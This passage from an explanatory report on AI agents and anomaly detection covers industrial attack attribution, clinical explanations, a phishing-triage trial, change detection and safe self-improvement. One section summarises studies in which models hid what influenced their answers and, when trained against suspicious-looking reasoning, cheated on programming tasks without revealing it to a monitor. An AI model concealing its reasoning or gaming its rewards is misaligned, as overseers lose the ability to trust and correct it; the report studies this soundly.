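More elaborate methods, including SHAP, did worse than raw error at the moment of the alarm, mainly because of timing. The readings passed to the attribution method are still mostly normal if the detector reacts at once, but the side effects have already spread if it reacts late. In one SWaT attack, the intruder falsified a chemical sensor, which made part of the plant shut down. The detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds after the attack began, when many other readings had also drifted from their forecasts.

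The best method, LEMNA, placed the manipulated component about 8% to 11% of the way down the list on average when the readings began exactly when the attack did, compared with 24% or 25% at the moment of the alarm. Investigators don't know the starting time during a real attack, but they can try different times afterwards. When the starting time was unknown, a weighted average of three methods, calculated 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, worked best. Valves that can only be open or closed remained hard to identify, as did small manipulations.

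The seven survey participants rated imaginary lists of suspects on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of ten that omitted the culprit 5% of the time scored 4.3, while a list of two that omitted it 20% of the time scored 2.9. At error rates close to the best method's, even a list of 20 scored only 3.1. Seven people are too few to settle how long the list should be, but their answers suggest that operators would use attribution as a starting point for a search.

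Another weakness is that many methods measure a sensor's contribution by replacing its reading with an average or a randomly chosen normal value, which can create combinations of readings the plant never produces. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead take the replacement from times when the rest of the plant was in a similar state. For the pump, that means about 5.3 bar, the usual pressure at 63 °C. A random choice might give 4.6 bar, which is normal only when the pump is cooler. They report that their method identified causes more accurately on SWaT and a second benchmark.

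Better replacements still don't show which of two related readings caused the other to change. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) examines a SWaT attack in which the intruder holds a tank's level reading at a low value and the tank overflows. Its method finds the variables most involved, but separating cause from effect still requires engineers' knowledge of the control logic and the order of events. A causal model can include that knowledge if someone supplies it. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) notes that an earlier causal system could trace how attacks spread through a network but did not model the physical process, so it was less useful when intruders falsified sensor values and the network looked normal.

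Reporting a wrong cause can be worse than reporting none if somebody acts on it. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) describes a simulated oilfield in which software classified deviations as caused by worn equipment, the weather or an attack. It detected every attack at the main site, but at the time of the alarm it attributed 58% of them to a fault or the weather. Acting on the most probable cause cost about twice as much as escalating every alarm, because the system treated the misattributed attacks as harmless. Six hours after the alarm, it identified 73% of attacks correctly. An agent that reported "cause not yet clear" for the first few hours would have been more useful than one that always reported the most probable cause.

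### The dispute over explaining one patient's risk

Doctors face the same problem when software explains a prediction about one patient. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that such explanations give false reassurance. For instance, a heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung. The heat map shows which part of the image affected the model's answer, but not what the model detected there, which might have been fluid or a scanner artefact. A doctor who expects pneumonia will probably assume it was fluid and trust the model more as a result.

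They add that an explanation is an approximation and can be wrong even when the prediction is right. They want hospitals to rely on thorough testing in varied groups of patients, much as doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, although nobody fully understands how. They still find explanations useful when developers audit a whole model.

One reply is that testing can miss errors that an explanation exposes. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described a well-known case in 2015, in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. The pattern would have appeared correct in a test on more records from the same hospitals, but a doctor who read the model's rules could see that sending such patients home would be dangerous. The example supports auditing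 a model, which Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

Explanations are useful for a single patient because the doctor may know something the model doesn't. If a sepsis alarm rests mainly on one lactate result and the nurse knows that the sample was mislabelled, naming the lactate prevents a mistake. This works only if the explanation is accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) therefore recommends models simple enough to read directly, such as short scoring rules, where the explanation is the calculation itself. Whether simple models are accurate enough depends on the task, and they are harder to justify for images than for tables of blood results.

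An experiment supports Ghassemi and colleagues, at least on heat maps. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it came with heat maps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the image. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance. Explanations matter most when the model is wrong, yet most clinicians apparently did not use the heat maps to recognise that it was.

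### A rationale and a record

A language-model agent can give a *rationale*, its own account of why it decided as it did, in ordinary sentences that are easier to read than a heat map or a list of sensors. But the model could often write an equally fluent rationale for the opposite verdict. A *record of evidence* lists the searches the agent ran, the period each one covered and what it returned, so a person can repeat them. In AIDA, the alert-triage system described earlier, ordinary software keeps this record.

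The agent in a Microsoft trial described below produced rationales of the first sort. In one example, it called an email harmless because it found no evidence of phishing, although it noted that the sender was new and the reputation of the sender's domain unknown. An analyst reading this would not know which checks had found no problem and which had had nothing to examine.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that link each verdict to the results of the searches behind it. The group's false-alarm rate was 14%, compared with 25% for a single agent with the same tools, but it took about two and a half minutes to handle a typical alert instead of 45 seconds. The developers, several of whom work for a security company, tested the verdicts but not whether analysts catch more errors when they read the linked evidence.

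CORTEX can also label an alert "undetermined" when the evidence is insufficient, which is more honest than guessing. But it counts these alerts as needing no action. A company that automatically closed every alert in the no-action group would repeat the mistake of treating an empty search as proof of safety.

The rationale an agent gives often doesn't reflect the real basis of its decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations.

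Models trained to reason at length before answering are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a note giving the supposed answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Similarly, a triage agent might close an alert because an old ticket said "probably the backup again", but give the login times as its reason. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

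Written reasoning reveals more when the model cannot do the task without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that were hard to use. The models' reasoning then nearly always showed that they were using the hints. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the first model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. A developer who rewards an agent for explanations that reviewers like could accidentally cause the same problem.

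A long investigation probably leaves a fairly informative trail of the agent's reasoning, but a quick decision to close an alert may not. This matters less when there is a good record of the evidence. For example, an analyst who can check that seven logins all succeeded and came from inside the company can judge whether the alert is harmless without knowing what the model was thinking.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

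Even a good record is useful only if people read it critically. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this with 167 professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Each analyst had to sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Chance determined which of three groups an analyst joined:

- The control group (52 people) had the emails in random order and no agent.
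- The "aware" group (56 people) had the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
- The "blind" group (59 people) had the same queue as the aware group but did not know that an agent had sorted it.

The agent was right about all 93 emails in the original collection, so Bono had to plant errors. Each queue contained one attack with a fake "harmless" verdict from the agent and one harmless email with a fake "malicious" verdict. For the fake "harmless" verdicts, Bono reused explanations the agent had written for similar genuine emails. For example, an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a real one.

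Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, assuming that the agent makes no errors and that the company closes, without human review, every email the agent labels harmless. The gain is threefold if the agent catches 80% of attacks, 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right, and 20% of emails are attacks. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

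The planted errors show how the verdicts changed the analysts' judgment.

| Email and verdict | Analysts' response | With agent | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, agent right | Called it an attack | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrongly said "malicious" | Called it an attack | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, agent wrongly said "harmless" | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

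Analysts who were given the agent's false "harmless" verdict missed the planted attack email 2.7 times as often as the control group. Each person had only one such email, so the comparison is between about 26 people who missed it with the false verdict and about nine who missed it in the control group. The true difference in miss rates could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

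Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. Analysts with the agent spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. But the six-point difference on false "malicious" verdicts has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect.

Relying on "harmless" verdicts was also reasonable in this experiment. Bono had told the analysts, correctly, that 95% of these verdicts were right. The control group flagged 83% of the planted attacks but also 35% of harmless emails. By Bayes' rule, if an analyst with that record flagged an email the agent had called harmless, it would have only about an 11% chance of being an attack. Overruling the agent would be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost more than eight times as much as a false alarm, and the payment scheme set the ratio at four. In a real company,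 one successful phishing email could easily cost thousands of times as much as checking a harmless one.

The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. In the aware group's queue, the planted attack was the only attack among the last 20 emails. In the control group's queue, a fifth of the emails were attacks, and they could appear anywhere. The blind group saw emails in the aware group's order but without the verdicts, so its results could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. However, the published breakdown by type of error compares only the aware and control groups.

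Bono recommends closing emails without review when the agent calls them harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway. The trial's figures make this less clear-cut. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the company catches 70%. When analysts reviewed the emails labelled harmless, they caught 54% of the planted attacks among them. Reviewing these emails would raise the total to 81%, but would take about 36 extra minutes per queue of 25. Whether that is worth the time depends on how often the agent misses an attack, and Microsoft's 80% detection rate may improve.

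### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an agent. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Even experts miss a larger share of anomalies when anomalies are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic, compared with 12% when they read the same mammograms in a session where half had cancer.

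Tiredness and false alarms may contribute, but a sensible observer would also demand stronger evidence for a rarer target. If b is the base rate, reporting a target is worthwhile when the evidence is more probable with a target than without one by a factor of at least

(1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this factor is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at a base rate of 1%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor at a base rate of 1% is also 1. The danger is that people adjust for how rare the target is but not for the harm a miss would do.

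The more attacks an agent catches, the fewer a reviewer will find among the alerts it closes. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack and the agent catches 95% of attacks, only about one in 20,000 closed alerts is an attack. A reviewer who checks 100 closed alerts a day would come across one about every 200 days. By then, the reviewer has good reason to expect the next closed alert to be harmless too.

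Airports deal with this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. A security team could plant known attacks among closed alerts in the same way, and a control room could use simulated faults. This makes targets less rare and measures how many of them people miss, which normal operation may never show. The planted cases need to be varied and realistic, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. They should also stay out of any system that can shut down equipment or change a patient's treatment.

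### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation also weakens the skills people need for the cases it cannot handle, because it takes over the routine work that maintained those skills. For example, an operator who has not controlled a reactor by hand for two years may have to take over when it is behaving in a way the agent doesn't recognise.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported possible signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that highlights polyps during the examination. In examinations without the software, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only a few months. But patients weren't randomly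 assigned, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The study also doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether practice reverses it.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those tasks are closer to what an agent's supervisor has to do. Operators who practise only the manual controls may therefore still be able to run a plant by hand but no longer recognise when they need to.

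## How quickly can an agent adapt to a new kind of event?

When nobody in the control room recognises a failure, the agent has to adapt to it without much help. It needs enough readings before it can raise an alarm. It may then have only seconds or minutes to change its plan during the event. Learning from the event, so that it handles the next one better, can take from a few minutes to several months.

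### How many readings an alarm takes

A detector that judges each reading separately is slow to notice a small but lasting change. Suppose normal readings follow a bell curve and engineers accept one false alarm per million readings. They must then set the alarm limit 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If a fault raises the average by one standard deviation, only about one reading in 11,000 will cross that limit.

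CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method that Page introduced in 1954, adds up weak evidence from many readings. For each reading x it calculates

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

where f₀ is the density of readings in normal operation and f₁ is their density after the change. The result is positive if x is more likely after the change than before it. CUSUM then updates a running total W, which starts at zero:

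W ← max(0, W + ℓ(x))

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. Because W cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that a fault would have to overcome first.

For a shift of one standard deviation, ℓ(x) is x − 0.5, with x measured in standard deviations from the normal average. If W starts at 0, readings of 1.2, 0.6, 1.9 and 0.8 would raise it to 0.7, then 0.8, 2.2 and 2.5. In normal operation each reading subtracts 0.5 on average, which keeps W close to zero, but after the shift each reading adds 0.5 on average.

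The average gain per reading after the change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D, which measures how different the two distributions are. An alarm therefore takes about b/D readings. The average number of readings between false alarms, γ, grows in proportion to eᵇ, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out. Choosing b = ln γ gives

delay ≈ ln γ / D

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the statistician Gary Lorden developed the first theory of this trade-off in 1971 and showed that CUSUM is close to optimal. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) restates his result that no method can do much better when false alarms are very rare.

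For a bell curve that shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. With one false alarm per million readings, ln γ is 13.8, and a shift of one standard deviation takes about 28 readings to detect, while a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 690. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five readings to the shorter delay and 115 to the longer one.

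These figures are approximate because the formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare (Xie, Zou and colleagues, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, 2021). A more precise formula by the statistician David Siegmund gives about 24 and 445 readings.

CUSUM also requires engineers to specify f₁, the distribution after the change, which is a more serious problem when the event is new. If they tune it for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is 0.2, each reading still lowers the running total by 0.3 on average, and the alarm would typically take more than 10,000 readings. They can run several versions at once, each tuned to a different size of shift, but each extra version adds false alarms unless they raise the thresholds.

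### From readings to minutes

Xie and colleagues point out that a delay of 60 readings is one second for a sensor that reports 60 times a second and two months for one that reports daily. The table converts the two delays above into time for typical reporting intervals. The last row shows how often a false alarm would occur across the whole site at a rate of one per million readings.

| | Chemical plant | Hospital | Company network |
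|---|---|---|---|
| Time between readings | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation | 84 minutes | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
| Delay for a shift of 0.2 | 34.5 hours | 7 days | 11.5 hours |
| Time between false alarms | 40 days (52 sensors) | 10 days (1,000 patients) | 100 minutes (10,000 computers) |

A runaway reaction can destroy a reactor in well under 84 minutes. At T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, an explosion killed four people about ten minutes after the first call about a cooling problem, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. But such a reaction soon moves the temperature by many standard deviations, and a CUSUM tuned for a shift of five standard deviations needs only one or two readings to detect it. The reporting interval then matters more than the statistics. At one reading every three minutes, two readings would take more than half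 of the ten minutes. For a heat exchanger that fouls over several months, a delay of a day or two would do little harm.

Clinicians have only a few hours to respond to sepsis. International guidelines from 2021 recommend antibiotics within an hour if a patient may be in septic shock. In a 2017 study of about 49,000 patients in New York hospitals, Seymour and colleagues found that each extra hour before staff completed the initial treatment was associated with 4% higher odds of death. The Epic model's first alert comes a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset, so a further delay of seven hours would use up most or all of that time. Calculating scores more often wouldn't necessarily help. If a nurse measures a patient's vital signs every four hours, the 16 scores calculated in between are based largely on the same measurements.

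Intruders are often faster. CrowdStrike, an American security company, measures how long criminals take to reach a second computer after breaking into the first. The average was 62 minutes in 2023 and 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest case in 2024 took 51 seconds. The average has probably fallen further since. A delay of 28 minutes would be barely short enough to stop the average intruder of 2024 and far too long to stop the fastest.

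Actual delays are much longer than the theory requires. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the intruders it investigated in 2024 had been in the network for a median of 11 days before they were discovered. Both companies sell security services, and their figures come from their own cases. Still, a gap between minutes and days suggests that the main problem is more likely a failure to collect the right data, or an alarm that somebody dismissed, than a shortage of readings.

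### Changing the plan while the event continues

An agent may report an anomaly in time but keep following a plan that no longer works. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on 227 simulated tasks in which something changes partway through. In one task, the agent has to send insulin to a clinic. After the vehicle has left, the clinic shortens its opening hours and the delivery deadline moves from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m. The agent has to discover this, move the shipment to another vehicle and plan a direct route. In 30 of the tasks, the change makes success impossible, and the agent should tell the user so.

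| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, at most one correction needed | 71 | 42% | 40% |
| Medium | 67 | 31% | 30% |
| Hard, with problems that may cascade | 59 | 24% | 24% |
| Impossible | 30 | 52% | 52% |
| All | 227 | 35% | 35% |

Hui and colleagues compared 20 general-purpose models, all released by spring 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. None of the models they gave eight attempts at each task solved half of the tasks. They also tested four models without the mid-task changes, and all four did better, so the changes account for at least part of the difficulty. Some of the rest may come from the tasks themselves, which a language model wrote and three people checked.

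In the failed attempts, agents repeatedly made three mistakes. They kept retrying the old plan after the situation had changed. They misread the cause, for instance by treating a new restriction as a typing error. They also stopped as soon as an action succeeded, without checking that the goal had been met. The cooling agent, for example, took "pump running" to mean that the reactor was cooling.

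Hui and colleagues then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 2,212 examples from which they had removed these mistakes, and followed this with reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 11% to 27%, still below the scores of the best large models. More than two-fifths of the gain came from the 30 impossible tasks, where its score rose from 10% to 64%. Learning when to give up is useful because an agent that reports failure early gives people more time to respond. But the same process and language model produced both the training examples and the test, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

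*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a game in which an agent crosses a grid, collects three pieces of a key and leaves through a door. The agent sees only the 25 squares around it, and sees some of them incorrectly. Hazards spread, conditions change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game can move the agent to another square. At step 100 the agent's own abilities change, so that moving becomes less reliable or looking around uses more energy.

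Versions of Google's Gemini 3 had the best success rates on all three grids, with 50% on the smallest, 42% on the middle one and 38% on the largest. With 50 games per grid, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so most of the differences between the leading models could be due to chance. Even a perfect player might not win every game, because in the standard setup the map shows only two of the three pieces, and the third has to come from a hidden square or from a special tile that produces one at most half of the time.

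Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time, with odd results, but each result comes from only five games. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because being moved let it explore without using its own moves. In the main test, the leading models' successful games took 23 to 85 steps on average, so most probably ended before the agent's abilities changed at step 100.

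In the record of the agents' actions, the leading models used energy to look around mainly in the first few steps and then mostly moved. This is efficient if the world stays the same, but an agent that gathers its information at the start of an emergency will be slow to notice when the emergency changes.

### Buying time for slow reasoning

In both tests, the simulated world waits for the agent's next action. But a drone keeps flying while a language model generates its response, and may hit something before it arrives. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines a fast detector, a slow language model and a flight planner that allows for the model's delay.

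The fast detector turns a description of what the drone observes into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares the embedding with those from earlier, normal flights and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. This check runs 20 times a second on a computer small enough for the drone to carry.

The alarm starts the language model, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use, such as landing in a nearby field. Meanwhile, the planner chooses only movements that keep every available fallback within reach for as long as the model might take to answer. In practice, this usually slows the drone down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback if the model answers within the time allowed and the drone moves as the planner predicts.

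In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the chosen fallback when the planner prepared fallbacks in advance and accounted for the model's delay. It reached the fallback in 23% of flights when the planner prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay, and in 15% when the planner started planning a fallback only after detecting the danger.

The 100% figure doesn't include wrong decisions by the language model. In a separate test on written scenarios, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies when it reasoned step by step, and misclassified 10% of the harmless ones as dangerous. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds in the tests with a real drone. At its speed of 2.5 metres a second, the simulated drone would fly about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 19. GPT-3.5 answered in about three seconds but raised nearly three times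 as many false alarms. Both models are now old, and a current one might be faster and more accurate.

In their main comparison of detectors, Sinha and colleagues set the fast detector's threshold so that 95% of normal observations passed. At 20 checks a second, the other 5% would produce one false alarm a second on average, although the alarms would tend to come in clusters. Requiring several suspicious observations in a row, or adding up the scores as CUSUM does, would reduce false alarms but add some delay.

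The design could also work in a plant that has a safe holding state, such as a reactor running at reduced feed, from which both shutdown and normal operation remain possible. It is harder to apply to a patient whose condition worsens while the model is computing its response.

### Learning from one incident

If an agent misses the early signs of a new kind of pump failure and engineers later work out what happened, the quickest way to use this knowledge is to store a note where the agent can search for it. The note can take effect within minutes, and anybody can read, correct or delete it. It helps only if the agent finds it and acts on it. The agent may not find it when a similar failure produces different symptoms. The agents that Engländer and colleagues tested often came across the complete solution to their task and ignored it. If the note identifies the wrong part as the cause, the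 agent could also repeat the mistake with more confidence.

A detector that compares observations with a stored collection, like the one on the drone, can learn almost as quickly. Engineers can add a harmless novelty to the collection, and the detector will then accept similar observations. They can also store the missed failure as an example of danger. In both cases, they have to decide how closely a new observation must match the stored one. If they allow too loose a match to a harmless example, the detector will also accept dangers that resemble it.

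Changing the alarm threshold takes seconds but doesn't change how the detector scores the new failure. Suppose a detector makes 2,880 decisions a day, its scores on normal readings follow a bell curve, and it missed a failure that scored 2.5 standard deviations above average because the threshold was 3. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would catch the same failure next time, but false alarms would rise from about four a day to 18.

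Retraining can take hours or weeks, but it is the only one of these methods that changes what the model itself has learned. With enough examples, the detector may learn to recognise variations of the failure that nobody has described. One incident is rarely enough, and repeating it in the training data adds no information.

Retraining can also erase older knowledge, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one, because the same parameters stored both skills. Mixing old examples into the new training data reduces the loss, which is why Malikussaid and Sutiyo kept earlier attacks in each round of their defender's training. A company therefore has to keep records of past incidents, and it should test every new version of its detector on them. Otherwise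 it might not find out for years that the detector has forgotten a rare failure, because normal operation would not reveal the loss.

### When a slow attack looks like drift

A detector that adapts to drift changes without anybody deciding that it should. A common method keeps a running average m and measures each new reading x against it:

m ← m + α(x − m)

The constant α determines how quickly the average follows the readings. If an intruder makes each reading higher than the last by a small amount r, the average soon rises at the same rate as the readings and stays r/α below them.

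Suppose α is 0.001 and the alarm limit is three standard deviations from the average. An intruder who stays one standard deviation ahead of the average can raise the readings by 0.001 standard deviations each time. At one reading every three minutes, this adds up to about 14 standard deviations in a month, but individual readings seldom cross the limit. CUSUM would detect a constant gap of one standard deviation within about 28 readings, so the intruder would have to move more slowly to avoid detection. Halving α halves the speed at which an intruder can move unnoticed, but the detector takes twice as long to adapt to a harmless change, such as a new supplier.

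*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines attacks of this type. They are much harder if the detector averages all past readings and never discards any, because each new reading moves the average less as the record grows. An intruder who always stays the same distance ahead of the average would have to wait until the record was 20 times as long to move the average by three times that distance. By then the detector would also barely adapt to real drift.

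Engineers can instead keep two baselines, one that adapts and one that they fix after inspecting the equipment and finding it sound. The fixed baseline would reveal the movement of 14 standard deviations, but it would also trigger an alarm after a legitimate change of similar size. A person would then have to decide whether to reset the fixed baseline.

A change can also be both drift and an emergency. When COVID-19 reached American hospitals in spring 2020, many patients arrived with fever and rapid breathing, which are also signs of sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts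 off in April 2020.

Some of the extra alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But the staff had no time to check so many alerts. A detector that adapted automatically would have produced fewer after a few weeks by treating the new patients as normal. It might then have missed those who were deteriorating.

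### An update that reached everyone at once

Security companies have good reason to update their detectors quickly, because intruders can spread within an hour. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules for recently observed attack methods to its software on Windows computers. One rule needed 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

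Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed every time they started often couldn't receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the program that checked new rules contained an error and let the faulty one through. Earlier rules of the same type had worked because they never used the 21st value. CrowdStrike released new software versions in stages and let customers delay them, but it sent rule updates to everyone at once. It has since started releasing rule updates in stages too.

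If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. The failure was immediate, so even a 15-minute pause before the next stage would probably have been enough to notice it. That delay would do little harm to most customers, though an intruder could use it to attack a company still waiting for the new rules.

A short pause after the first computers receive an update reveals crashes and floods of false alarms, but not whether the detector now misses more attacks, because a missed attack produces no signal and few of those computers will be under attack.

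### Slow approval for new tools

An agent that improves itself needs a way to test changes before keeping them. *MedRSI* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical agent that reviews its own wrong diagnoses and builds new tools to avoid repeating them, such as a program that measures part of the optic nerve in a photograph of the eye. The agent worked with patient records collected earlier, so its mistakes harmed nobody.

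A tool that improves diagnosis on a small group of patients goes into an experimental pool, where the working agent can't use it. The tool is then tested on three more groups. It enters the permanent collection only if it raises *balanced accuracy* by more than half a percentage point on average and the remaining mistakes are no more harmful overall. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which the agent correctly classifies sick and healthy people. On two tasks, detecting glaucoma and heart disease, the agent proposed 118 tools over 20 rounds. Of these, 41 entered the pool and 16 entered the permanent collection.

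Wu and colleagues compared this with adding each tool to the glaucoma agent as soon as it helped on one group.

| | Immediate approval | Approval after three more groups |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy at round 8 | 89.6% | 88.6% |
| Balanced accuracy at round 20 | 82.4% | 94.1% |
| Balanced accuracy at round 30 | 76.9% | 94.4% |
| Tools at round 30 | 57 | 18 |

One tool helps explain the decline. It scored the texture of the optic nerve's rim and improved balanced accuracy by 6.1 points on the patient group used to discover it. On the next three groups it lowered accuracy by 2.3, 5.4 and 3.1 points, because it had learned features that depended on the camera and the lighting. When tools were approved immediately, the agent used this one in 81% of later glaucoma cases, and within four rounds it had built three more tools to process the misleading scores.

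Waiting for one more group instead of three gave 84.7% at round 30. Waiting for five gave 94.3%, no better than waiting for three, and delayed every tool by two more rounds.

The groups in the glaucoma trials were very small for testing a margin of half a point. The trials divided 200 photographs among three groups. If about one eye in nine had glaucoma, as in the final test set, each group contained roughly eight eyes with the disease. Diagnosing one more of these correctly raises the group's balanced accuracy by about six points, so chance could easily push a tool over or under the margin. The final test set had only about 23 eyes with glaucoma, so the published range of 92.8% to 95.4% at round 20 looks too narrow. But the 17.5-point difference at round 30 is large enough that slow approval probably did help.

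Which mistakes the agent tried to fix also mattered. MedRSI gives priority to errors that could do more harm, such as sending home a patient with advanced glaucoma. When Wu and colleagues gave all errors equal priority, the agent spent most of its early effort on borderline cases, and at round 20 it made serious errors on 4.0% of test cases, compared with 1.5% when more harmful errors came first. The case for prioritizing by harm is even stronger for an agent that handles rare anomalies, because its most frequent mistakes will nearly always be false alarms.

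Slow approval would be much harder for truly rare events. If a plant has one kind of failure once a year, collecting three groups of eight examples would take 24 years. The plant could still test a new tool on normal records, past incidents and simulated faults before using it. Those tests would show whether the tool causes false alarms or makes the agent worse at handling familiar failures, but they would be weak evidence of whether it will catch the next unfamiliar one.

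### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a company that significantly changes the software in an authorised medical device normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new review. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to instead ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without another application.

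Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Component Testing* that the FDA has finalised its guidance on these plans for devices that use AI, but its guidance on managing such devices over their lifetime is still a draft. There is also little research on how to test agents that change. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents, of which 105 dealt mainly with how agents behave on tasks and only 14 with whether their behaviour stays acceptable over time.

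A plan could cover retraining a sepsis model on each hospital's patients every year and set a minimum sensitivity for each new version. It could hardly cover the tools that MedRSI invents, because nobody knows in advance what they will be. A plan written in 2019 could not have specified how to adapt a sepsis model to COVID-19, but it could have set a limit on the number of alerts above which the hospital would stop relying on the model and call the company.

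## When should an agent act without waiting for a person?

An agent should act on its own when acting costs less, on average, than holding back. Write p for the probability that the anomaly is real, C_f for the cost of a needless action, and C_m for the loss that acting would prevent. An agent that acts wastes C_f whenever nothing was wrong, so acting costs (1 − p)·C_f on average. Doing nothing costs p·C_m. Acting is therefore cheaper when

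p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

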